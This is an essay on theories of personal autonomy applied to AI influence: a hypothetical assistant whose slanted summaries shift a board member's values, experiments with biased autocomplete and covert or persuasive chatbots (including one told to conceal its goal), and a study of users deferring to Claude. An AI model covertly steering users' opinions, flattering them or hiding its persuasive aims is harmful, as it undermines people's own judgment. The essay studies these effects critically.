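Killmister tests theories of autonomy on two young women, Julie and Meredith. Each has recently begun a relationship with a much older man, who remarks one morning that he would find her more attractive if she had larger breasts. After thinking it over, Julie leaves him, while Meredith decides to have breast enlargement surgery. Most people would have some doubt about Meredith's autonomy and none about Julie's. Killmister doesn't treat these reactions as final, but expects a good theory to explain what else we would need to know to judge their autonomy.

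Suppose Julie left because she believes that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. Her parents deliberately taught her this when she was too young to assess it, and now she could not give it up. Mele's 1995 condition disqualifies this sort of childhood learning, as Killmister objected, even if the adult finds it reasonable. So the condition casts doubt on Julie's autonomy, which had seemed secure.

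Christman has no trouble with Julie, but Meredith may also pass his test if she knows where her idea of beauty came from and approves of it, which is a problem for him. Killmister partly defends him. She argues that if Meredith absorbed only some sexist norms, she has other values from which to criticise them, and if she reconciles the two, the norms become hers. If her upbringing supplied all her values, anyone who says they aren't really hers must be assuming a true self untouched by society, which most of Christman's critics don't believe in.

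This is a good reply to critics who think they know what Meredith really wants. But a critic can instead say that Meredith's upbringing limited what she can consider, which is a claim about her abilities and requires no hidden self. Christman already accepts a similar claim about severely restrictive education, so the disagreement is partly over how restrictive an upbringing has to be to undermine autonomy.

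Killmister's own theory is more demanding than Christman's. For a value to be fully Meredith's, she must positively endorse it, and her endorsement must survive full knowledge of its history and of other relevant facts, including how patriarchy has tended to affect women who grow up in it. Her autonomy also depends on how well she understands the operation and her own motives, whether her intention reflects her values, and whether she gets the operation she intended. All of these come in degrees, so Meredith can be more or less autonomous in each respect.

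A moral mistake can also reduce her autonomy, but only if it defeats something she cares about. If Meredith is committed to justice and wrongly thinks that implants have nothing to do with patriarchy, her action conflicts with her commitment. Without that commitment, the same mistake may not reduce her autonomy at all. Better principles could therefore make her less autonomous, which is a little odd but follows from measuring her choice against her own values.

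Killmister also suggests how an upbringing could do harm without teaching any particular preference. If a girl is taught that people like her are irrational, she may come to distrust her own perceptions and be unable to use what she knows. The deferential wife might know that the new city will make her lonely and still not treat this as relevant to whether she should move. A procedural theorist can count that as a loss of competence without ruling out deference itself.

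### Deferring again each day

Walsh proposes judging deference at many points in time. She keeps a competence requirement but replaces non-alienation with what Westlund calls dialogical reflection, a readiness to answer for one's choices when someone, real or imagined, sees them differently. A wife who can explain why she defers to her husband has this readiness, even if no argument would change her mind, but one who can only repeat his reasons does not.

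Walsh gives up non-alienation because it depends too much on how a person looks back on her life, and because people can be autonomous while disliking parts of themselves. A devoted mother with a demanding career may resent juggling the two and still stand by each decision she makes. Walsh also describes a woman who treasures her arranged marriage but won't consider one for her daughter. She rejects the pressure that began the marriage and now autonomously chooses to stay in it, and an assessment at a single moment would miss one or the other.

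On this approach, someone can autonomously prefer not to decide, as long as she can still see that she could do otherwise. Walsh's example is a nun who vows obedience for life. In making the vow, she predicts what her future self will choose, but she can't make that choice in advance. Her obedience may still be autonomous if she never considers leaving, or thinks that leaving would be wicked, but not if she can no longer conceive of leaving as an option. A slave's obedience isn't autonomous, because slavery takes away his later choices whatever he thinks about them.

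Killmister has two objections to using answerability as the test. Some people give short, unyielding answers because they have reached beliefs they can't justify further, such as that God exists or that life is precious, and these may be the beliefs most deeply their own. Other people answer fluently for things they did not choose. The hypnotist Albert Moll told a subject that when he woke he should wrap a flowerpot in a cloth, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. When asked why he had done this, the man said he had wrapped the plant because it looked cold, chosen the sofa because it was near the fire, and bowed because he was pleased with his idea.

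Walsh's attention to the past helps with the flowerpot case, because the man was not competent under hypnosis, but it helps less with the wife. Looking back may reveal that she learned to defer before she could imagine an alternative, but Walsh doesn't say how much this counts against her autonomy if she can imagine one now. Walsh also concedes that the approach relies on the person's own view of those earlier moments, which the same upbringing may have influenced.

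A wife with no money may also be able to imagine leaving in great detail and still be unable to leave. Rodríguez Apólito therefore proposes dividing the cases. If power is so fixed that nothing the person could do would reverse it, we should conclude that she lacks autonomy without consulting her view. If she could loosen its hold by examining and changing herself, we should apply a stricter version of Christman's test. This division seems sensible, though the wife could move from one group to the other by getting a job.

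### Rosa looks back

Rosa was not raised to defer, but the assistant influenced her somewhat as a family influences a child, because its weekly summaries called hearings "delays" as if this were obvious. She still has her vote, is glad to let the system decide, and thinks her old insistence on hearings was vanity. She is competent to act on this preference and can reflect on her values in general. The result of Christman's 2009 test therefore depends on how the imagined reflection would go, and at least three details of that reflection could change the result.

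Rosa's reaction may depend on how fully we describe the history. In a short version, the town brought in an assistant, Rosa saw its results every week for three years, and she came to care more about speed. All of this is true, and she would readily accept it. If we add that every summary listed hearings as delays and that nobody ever gave her an argument for doing so, she might become uneasy. Suppose she then learned that a neighbouring town used the same system, but its summaries listed hearings under "applicants heard", and its board still holds them and would fight to keep them. She might feel for the first time that her love of speed had come from outside.

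Christman requires only a minimally adequate history, which he defines, as quoted by Rodríguez Apólito, as one consistent with "accepted evidence and known causal sequences". The short version probably meets this standard until someone compares the two towns. It may then fail, because the heading has become a known cause. Rosa's acceptance could therefore stop being autonomous when somebody publishes the comparison, even if she never reads it and nothing about her has changed. Killmister's requirement of full knowledge avoids this result, but nobody could ever be sure of having met it. The same three years could also be described as "she learned on the job" or "the software trained her", and Rosa might accept her preference under one description and disown it under the other.

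The result also depends on which alternatives Rosa can picture. Christman has written that a person reflects adequately if she can realistically imagine choosing otherwise. When Rosa tries, she remembers the old board's backlog and the families waiting in damp rooms, and she is content with the system. She may never think of letting the system approve the easy cases while the board hears every family the system would refuse. If she did, she might wonder why she had given up so much to save a little time. Reflecting under varied conditions could bring this out if they included an afternoon with a refused family, but would be less likely to if they were only different moods at her own desk.

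Her life story will not settle the matter for her. An acceptable version has to account for the years when she fought for hearings. She could say that she was vain and grew out of it, or that she made a promise to the applicants and failed to keep it. Both stories are coherent, and which one she finds acceptable may depend on the standards she learned from the summaries.

Finally, Rosa might ask the assistant to help her think. This would be useful because it has all the files and could show her what refused families used to say at their hearings, much of which she has forgotten. But if it used its own summaries to explain how her views had changed, it would again describe the hearings as delays. The assistant doesn't guarantee a particular result, as Christman's distorting factors do, but it could still make one more likely. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, conversations with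 a chatbot briefly shifted people's priorities.

We could exclude any help from the source of the influence, but that seems too strict, since a grown daughter can learn a lot by asking her parents why they raised her as they did. A more reasonable test would have Rosa go over the question once with the assistant, once alone with the old files, and once with the board's first chairman. If she stayed content throughout, that would be good evidence that her acceptance is her own. If she were content with the assistant but dismayed with the chairman, Christman's wording would not settle which reaction to count. We also couldn't simply prefer the human helper, since the chairman ran those hearings for years and would like to have them back.

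## A biased writing assistant that shifts its users' opinions

Rosa is hypothetical, but experimenters have measured an influence rather like that of her summaries. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) studied autocomplete, software that suggests how to finish a sentence as someone types it. It reports two preregistered experiments, with plans recorded beforehand and 2,582 participants in all. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar effect among people writing about social media.

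### Two experiments with autocomplete

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes experiments in which participants wrote a short essay in a word processor the researchers had built. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others received suggestions from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model set to favour testing. Phrases of about 24 words appeared as they typed, and pressing the tab key added a phrase to the essay. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated topics to keep them from guessing its purpose.

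On a five-point scale, people who used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

About 30 per cent of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because people who reject suggestions may differ from the others in ways that also affect their opinions. But it suggests that the assistant can move a person's opinion towards the view in its suggestions even if they accept none of them.

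In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant considering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested text saying that it should be, because the American constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group did not.

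Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected that telling people about the bias would help.

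The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so they can't say how long the change lasted. They also asked participants about public issues, not whether they would be content with less say over anything. Someone's view of fracking may be fairly easy to change because she has never had to act on it, whereas Rosa knows from years of experience what her vote could do.

### Could they have noticed?

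Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, propose a condition that seems to fit these results. They consider how the values of professionals who use AI to help them decide can change gradually over many uses. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a change authentic, but Buijsman and his co-authors find it plausible that the person must at least be able, in principle, to become aware of it. Otherwise she can't tell whether the change supports or undermines her practical identity.

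The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a person who can notice a change can also judge it, and she might judge that it isn't her own.

Buijsman and colleagues cite the social media experiment as evidence that people miss such changes. Only 10 per cent of its participants detected the assistant's bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't. The results of Williams-Ceci and colleagues seem to support this too. However, these figures show that people did not notice, while the condition concerns whether they could have. Participants in the second experiment could have noticed very easily if the researchers had shown them the numbers recorded for their opinions before and after.

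If that is enough to be "in principle able", every participant met the condition, as would almost anyone who keeps a diary or has a friend with a good memory. The condition would then exclude very little. If we instead require that a person be likely to notice by herself, most participants would fail. But most people would also fail for opinions they have picked up from colleagues and newspapers, so this reading is too strict.

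It seems better to ask whether the person's circumstances give her a realistic opportunity to notice. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This also gives him a record to compare with what he thinks afterwards. A housing board could do the same by having its members decide a few cases each month before they see the system's recommendation. This reading fits with the broader aim of Buijsman and colleagues, who want organisations to design the work around an AI system so that people have reason to stop and reflect. But it also implies that whether a change in someone's values is authentic depends partly on what records her employer keeps.

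The condition also requires people to be aware that their values have shifted. A participant could know that the assistant was biased without knowing that her opinion had moved, or know that it had moved but attribute the change to having thought harder. The warnings and debriefings were about the bias, and the people who received them may never have realized that their own opinions had shifted. So the failure of these interventions doesn't show that awareness of a shift is useless.

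An experiment on financial advice comes closer to testing awareness of being influenced. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, 59 per cent reconsidered their ranking, against 35 per cent when it didn't. Participants who received the fitted arguments felt more influenced and moved towards the AI's recommendation, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. This suggests that people can sense an influence and go along with it without deciding that the adviser deserves to influence them, although a ranking of stocks is hardly part of anyone's practical identity.

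### Keeping the opinion after the debriefing

After the writing task, the researchers told some participants that the suggestions had been biased. On average, these participants kept the opinions they had just acquired, which raises the harder problem of whether they had made those opinions their own. Participants warned beforehand are less useful here, since they had no new opinion to reflect on when they received the warning.

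They arguably passed Christman's non-alienation test, because they learned something about where their opinion came from and did not reject it. Keeping an opinion after learning its source is often sensible. A woman may learn that a one-sided documentary first turned her against fracking, think about the reasons it gave her, and find several of them good. Similarly, the fact that a court can't undo an execution is a reason to oppose the death penalty, no matter who points it out.

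Ben Colburn's account gives this reading some support, because it defines an influence as covert only if it has to stay hidden to work. If participants understood how the assistant had affected them and still kept their opinions, its influence did not depend on concealment and so would not be covert by Colburn's definition, though most people would call it covert.

Alternatively, being told about the bias may fall well short of the sustained and varied reflection that Christman's test requires. Science News compares the disclaimer the researchers tried with the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A user can't learn from such a notice what she thought three weeks ago, or which parts of her essay she would not have written alone. Since most participants believed that the assistant hadn't influenced them, she could accept the notice and assume that it applied to other people. She would then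 keep her opinion because she didn't think it came from the assistant, without having considered whether she would be content if it had.

The second explanation seems more likely, partly because of an experiment on sycophantic AI, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with such a system. A label saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and think it less objective. But the label did not reliably change the AI's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People can evidently think less of an adviser without reconsidering what they concluded with its help.

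Telling people that a claim is false works better than telling them that the assistant was biased. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants' belief in the theories rose substantially, and later corrections reversed the rise. A correction tells someone that a claim she relied on is false, whereas learning that an assistant was biased doesn't show that any of its arguments is wrong. On the death penalty, nobody can supply the right answer as a correction. The debriefed participants were therefore not necessarily stubborn or careless, since they may have had no reason to think that any particular argument was bad.

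It is also unclear what they would have needed to know. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological mechanism, and mentioned three candidates:

- People may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they had written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency.
- They may have inferred their opinion from the essay, as an outsider reading it would.
- The assistant's arguments may simply have come to mind more easily afterwards.

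A thoughtful participant could react differently to each of these. If certain arguments had become easier to recall, she might not mind, since the same thing happens when she reads a book. But the weaker effect of the fixed list suggests that easier recall wasn't the only cause. If she had inferred her opinion from her essay, she mistakenly treated sentences the assistant had shaped as evidence of what she already thought. And if she changed her mind to avoid feeling inconsistent, she resembles the fox, who also changed a judgment to make himself more comfortable.

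A participant who passes Christman's test today could therefore fail it once psychologists identify the mechanism, just as Rosa could fail it once somebody compared the two towns.

### A more informative debriefing

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing what they tell people and what they ask afterwards. They could repeat the second experiment, then show each participant in one group her opinion from weeks before, her opinion now, and every suggestion that appeared while she wrote. They would also show her how much people's opinions changed with and without the assistant, because her own change might have another cause. A second group would get the ordinary debriefing, and a third would spend the same time on feedback about spelling.

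The researchers would then ask her separately what she now thinks about the issue, whether she believes the assistant changed her mind, and whether she regards her current opinion as her own. They should also ask whether the opinion feels foreign to her and whether she would rather have her old one back.

If she agrees that the assistant changed her mind and still stands by her new opinion, this is good evidence of non-alienation. But if she stands by it only because she denies the influence, she has not yet reflected on how she came to hold it. If people who see their own figures return to their old opinions while people given the ordinary debriefing do not, the ordinary debriefing was not a fair way to apply the test. The researchers would need to report individual results as well as averages, because an unchanged average could hide the fact that some people returned to their old opinions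 while others became more committed to their new ones.

Participants would need more than one session. They could return over several weeks and answer again after writing about the issue unaided, after using an assistant biased the other way, and after talking to someone who disagrees with them. A group that never learns of the bias would have to return as well, because opinions may drift back by themselves, which could be mistaken for rejection. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later.

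It would help to let people act on what they learn. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants who had chosen a book could reconsider their choice after a debriefing. The share who kept their book fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the condition. That so few changed their minds is as ambiguous as the autocomplete result, because some may just have wanted the book. Asking participants why they kept it would have helped explain the result, but the researchers didn't ask.

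A last addition would be to vary the direction of the bias, so that some participants get an assistant that favours the death penalty and others get one that opposes it. If both groups stood by the opinions their assistants gave them, even after full disclosure and weeks of reflection, each participant would pass Christman's test. But she would have passed it with the opposite opinion had she been given the other assistant. Christman could fairly reply that the same is true of people raised in different religions, and that we don't usually conclude that their faith isn't their own. Still, the result would show that passing the test isn't evidence that an attitude is independent of whoever shaped it.

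### Hidden and open persuasion

Much of the worry about autocomplete is that its influence is hidden. A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that hidden influence may be weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

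This doesn't refute the philosophers who object mainly to hidden influence, because their claim is about the kind of influence, not its size. If someone slips a forged letter into a file and it changes one judge's mind, she has a complaint she would not have against a barrister who persuaded the whole bench. A 1-point shift from hidden influence could be less a person's own than a 21-point shift that followed an argument she knew she was having.

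But it does make hiddenness a poor guide to where AI is likely to change what people think. If most of the change comes from open conversation, a theory that condemns only concealment applies to little of it. Buijsman and colleagues also expect unnoticed shifts to accumulate through repeated use, partly because of an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI on medical images kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Over eight weeks of covert argument, however, hardly any such shift accumulated in political opinions.

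However, the covert chatbot could influence users only when its subject came up, and people may not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. Autocomplete users were already writing their views on the issue. The chatbot's small effect may therefore be due to few opportunities as much as to concealment. Rosa's summaries resemble autocomplete in this respect, since they arrived every week and were always about her work.

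Even people who know they are talking to an AI may not know that it has been told to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Prominently labelling it as AI made no real difference, unsurprisingly, since nearly everyone already knew. When the researchers also disclosed its persuasive purpose and its instructions, including one to conceal its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reduced the effect by a similar proportion, about 48 per cent, just by warning people that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively.

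About half the effect of these conversations depended on people not having the chatbot's purpose in mind, even though they could see its arguments. An objection to hidden influence applies to that half. It applies less easily to the rest, because people who knew what the chatbot was trying to do still moved by 6 points, and some of them were presumably convinced by the arguments.

People may even be less guarded when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which all participants debated a matter of opinion with a language model, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more open to its position, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. However, the topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, a choice few people care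 to defend, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite other research in which the speaker's supposed identity made little difference. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat openness as proof that a person has thought something through.

Warnings roughly halved the effect of persuasive conversations but did not change the effect of autocomplete, possibly because a conversation gives people someone to argue with. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that participants who knew the chatbot's purpose reported more counterarguing. Autocomplete suggests an ending to the writer's own sentence, which she can delete or type over without having to say what is wrong with it. Williams-Ceci thinks warnings might work if they appeared alongside the suggestions.

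The contrast is awkward for Christman's older test, under which an opinion is less autonomous if the person would have resisted the influence that formed it. People warned about persuasion in conversation did resist, which suggests that many of those without a warning would have too, so their new opinions look less autonomous. People who knew about the bias in autocomplete did not resist, so their opinions look more autonomous, even though most people would find autocomplete the more troubling influence. They may not have objected to it, or they may have objected but been unable to do anything about it, in which case the influence comes closer to bypassing their judgment. We can't tell which happened from how far their opinions moved.

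Rosa's assistant could have argued openly instead of writing slanted summaries. It could have told her that it thought the board should give up its vote, explained why, and answered her questions until she agreed. An hour of this might have changed her view more than three years of slanted headings. If she had pressed it about the families who lost their hearings and found its answers good, it would be hard to deny that her new view was her own. But if she had let its points pass because she saw no use in arguing with a machine, she would have done very little of the thinking herself, even though she knew exactly what was influencing her.

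## People who hand value judgments to a chatbot

In the experiments with a biased autocomplete, the experimenters chose the topics people wrote about, but in ordinary use some people ask a chatbot of their own accord whether they behaved badly or whom they should forgive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

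### Three ways to be disempowered

The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are not true to her values;
3. her actions don't fit her values.

The word "situationally" distinguishes this from having little power. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his position and acts on his own values within it.

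Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into feeling that economic needs should come first, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might keep her view but, short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment and submit something that doesn't express that view.

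The authors use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations. They think each person has to discover her own, an idea they connect with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. An assistant that replaces her value judgments with its own may therefore disempower her, even if the intentions behind it are good.

The second condition compares a person's judgments with her values, which works as long as her values stay the same. If the conversations also changed her values, her judgment that jobs matter more than trees would match them, and the comparison would show no problem. Frankfurt's and Watson's tests have the same gap. According to the paper, values can also be inauthentic, for instance because of manipulation, but its definition gives no way to tell when they are.

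Sharma and colleagues argue that deference disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that aren't true to her values. They note that children rightly defer to their parents, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. They thus side with procedural theorists such as Friedman and Walsh, who hold that deference can be autonomous. They treat lost skills similarly. On their view, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered if he has GPS.

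### How the classifiers worked

Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for distortion. A doctor has this kind of potential because she controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes his understanding of his illness, but whether she disempowers him depends on how she uses that position. Distortion is actualised when the user adopts a false belief, or judges or acts against her own values.

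Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as most coding help, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. For value judgments, the rating is "none" if, for example, the user works out her own position with the help of Claude's questions. It is "moderate" if she regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong, and "severe" if she treats Claude's values as more authoritative than her own.

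The ratings for value judgments mostly reflect deference, which need not be disempowering. Someone who had thought for years about where to seek moral guidance, and had settled on Claude, would get a high rating. This is consistent, since the ratings are only for potential disempowerment, but it means the figures can't be read as counts of people who have lost their autonomy.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for risk factors such as vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because even random ratings on a four-level scale would meet it at least half the time. In a separate check, the screening step wrongly removed about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

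Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had been actualised. The researchers refined its instructions using a few real examples of reality and action distortion. They found no example of actualised value-judgment distortion, so they could not test whether Opus would detect one.

### What the study found

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Actualised |
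|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

Actualised action distortion was slightly more common than severe potential for it because cases with moderate potential could also be actualised. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion.

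The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of some kind varied widely by topic. It was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent each for society and culture and for health, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The University of Michigan reports that requests for personal advice made up only around 6 per cent of conversations with Claude in a later Anthropic study, and that 12 per cent of those requests concerned relationships.

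Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics.

However, people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of person who rates them may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles. As the models made fewer simple mistakes, people had fewer to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

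Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships. But a less sycophantic model can still tell people whether to leave a partner.

### Scripts, verdicts and submission

To protect privacy, the researchers used a model to sort similar conversations into groups and summarise each group. In one group, people let Claude run their romantic correspondence for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. The users generally sent what it wrote and immediately returned for the next message.

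Others asked for moral verdicts on whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or whether they owed a relative anything, and they rarely disputed the answer. In its summary, Anthropic emphasises that people actively sought this guidance and describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency. Anthropic is right that they asked, but a person who asks "am I wrong?" wants an opinion on one quarrel, and she has not thereby agreed to let the answers change her idea of what counts as wrong.

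A smaller number of users treated Claude as an authority over them. Some called it "Master", "Daddy" or their guru, asked its permission to eat or sleep, and told it that it knew better than they did. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Some of this was role play, and the most common role was expert or mentor, which is less alarming. Still, among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actualised distortion were more frequent the more strongly users deferred to Claude.

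In about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many soon expressed regret, saying that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. This is close to what Christman means by alienation, since they felt that something foreign had acted through them. By contrast, most people who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them, kept those beliefs.

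### Do people want to defer?

For each of the three kinds, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than of conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may expose a weakness in training AI on short-term ratings or reflect a "robust human desire to defer".

A man who asks Claude whether to resign may give its answer a thumbs up because it flatters him, because it is quick, or because he no longer has to decide. The rating doesn't show which. Only the last reason would be a desire to defer, and even then he may want to defer only about this job.

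The study also tested a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which responses people will like. On 360 invented conversations, choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

The pattern of approval changed when distortion was actualised. Approval was well below average for actualised value-judgment and action distortion, though it stayed above average for reality distortion. It would be natural to conclude that people turn against deference once they see its results. But Opus counted value-judgment and action distortion as actualised only if the user expressed something like regret, and people who regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. The paper itself gives this explanation. (The low approval figure also implies that Opus flagged at least a few cases of actualised value-judgment distortion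 among the rated conversations, though it flagged none in the main sample.)

### Changes that nobody regrets

Opus could classify a case as actualised reality distortion without any sign of regret, as long as the user clearly came to believe something false because of Claude. The study could therefore find people who were still convinced that someone was spying on them. For value judgments, the user had to adopt a value from the conversation and later regret or disown it because of Claude's influence. If she thought the new view over and felt that it represented her, the instructions classed the change as moral learning.

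Suppose a woman has always believed that grown children owe their parents care. Over one winter she repeatedly asks Claude whether it would be wrong to stop visiting her difficult father, and each time it tells her that she owes him nothing. By spring she agrees and feels relieved. The instructions list relief as a sign of legitimate development. She would count as a case of distortion only if she came back to say that Claude had talked her into something she didn't believe, which is less likely the more completely her values have changed.

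The absence of detected cases could therefore mean that Claude gave nobody values that were not their own, or that it gave some people such values and they accepted them. Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations is good evidence that very few people, probably fewer than 1 in 500,000, tell Claude in the same conversation that it gave them values they reject. But it is almost no evidence about how many people took on values that were not their own.

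Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof of absence. They compare the situation to relationships in which people lose themselves and realise this only years later. A longer study could find those people, but however long it ran, it would miss anyone who never came to regret the change.

One summary in the study offers weak evidence that such people exist. It describes users who asked Claude about spending, drinking and dating, and who often adopted its moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards, without reasoning independently. Their values seem to have changed without anyone regretting it. The evidence is weak because a model wrote the summaries, and the researchers found that they were not always accurate.

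Experiments provide firmer evidence that conversations can change moral judgments for some time. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes 53 people who rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a chatbot given no such instruction. Their judgments moved in the intended direction only on the first four, and the effect was larger two weeks later. They remained unaware that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them.

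In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that favoured either moral rules or the best overall consequences. Two weeks later, they still leaned further towards its principles than they had at the start. Rahman and colleagues used chatbots with no such slant and found only a brief shift. So lasting change is possible, but these experiments can't show how often it happens with chatbots that weren't set up to cause it. People's judgments about a few scenarios may also change without any change in their deeper values.

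Regret can also mislead in the other direction. If two men send the same message, written by Claude, to two women, and one gets a warm reply while the other gets blocked, only the second is likely to protest that the message wasn't really him. The woman with the difficult father might also feel guilty in June because an aunt called her heartless. Like the man in Watson's example who still feels averse to divorce, she might feel this way because of her upbringing while still standing by her new view.

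### Which theory could tell the difference?

To establish whether someone's values have changed, researchers need measurements before and after, and a comparison group, as with the autocomplete users' opinions. Theories of autonomy cannot establish this. They differ over what else researchers would need to know to judge whether the values are the person's own.

Structural theorists would say the woman's view is her own if she is wholehearted about not visiting her father, even if the view is new. They would not count the study's failure to detect accepted changes as a defect, because they don't consider changes accepted wholeheartedly to be distortions.

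A substantive theorist could object to the content of some of the attitudes in the transcripts. A user who calls Claude "Master" and asks permission to sleep has a subservient attitude, whatever its origin. But this approach doesn't settle the woman's case, because people can autonomously hold either view about what children owe their parents.

On Christman's theory, the users who regretted their messages had reflected without prompting and found something foreign to them. Users who express no regret may not have passed his test, because they may never have considered how their views arose. The woman would need something like the fuller debriefing suggested for the autocomplete users, in which she could review her beliefs from the autumn and her conversations from the winter. Even that would not help if Claude had also supplied the standards she uses to judge them.

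Mele's theory is the most promising because it depends on how her view developed, not on her reaction to it. Transcripts show whether Claude gave her considerations to weigh or just repeated that she owed her father nothing. They can't show which of these moved her, but an experiment could help. Some volunteers would discuss a family obligation with an assistant that gives reasons and no verdict, and others with one that gives verdicts and no reasons. If bare verdicts changed people's values just as much, that would suggest that such changes don't require reasons, and would cast doubt on changes that followed repeated verdicts.

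A verdict can still be a reason for someone who has good grounds to trust the adviser, as when a patient believes her doctor. The researchers would therefore also have to ask why people trusted the assistant, and whether they would have trusted it as much if it had said the opposite. They would also need to know each person's earlier values, because a new value meets Mele's condition if enough of the person's older values support it. The woman may have thought for years that her father had forfeited her care, and only needed to hear someone say it.

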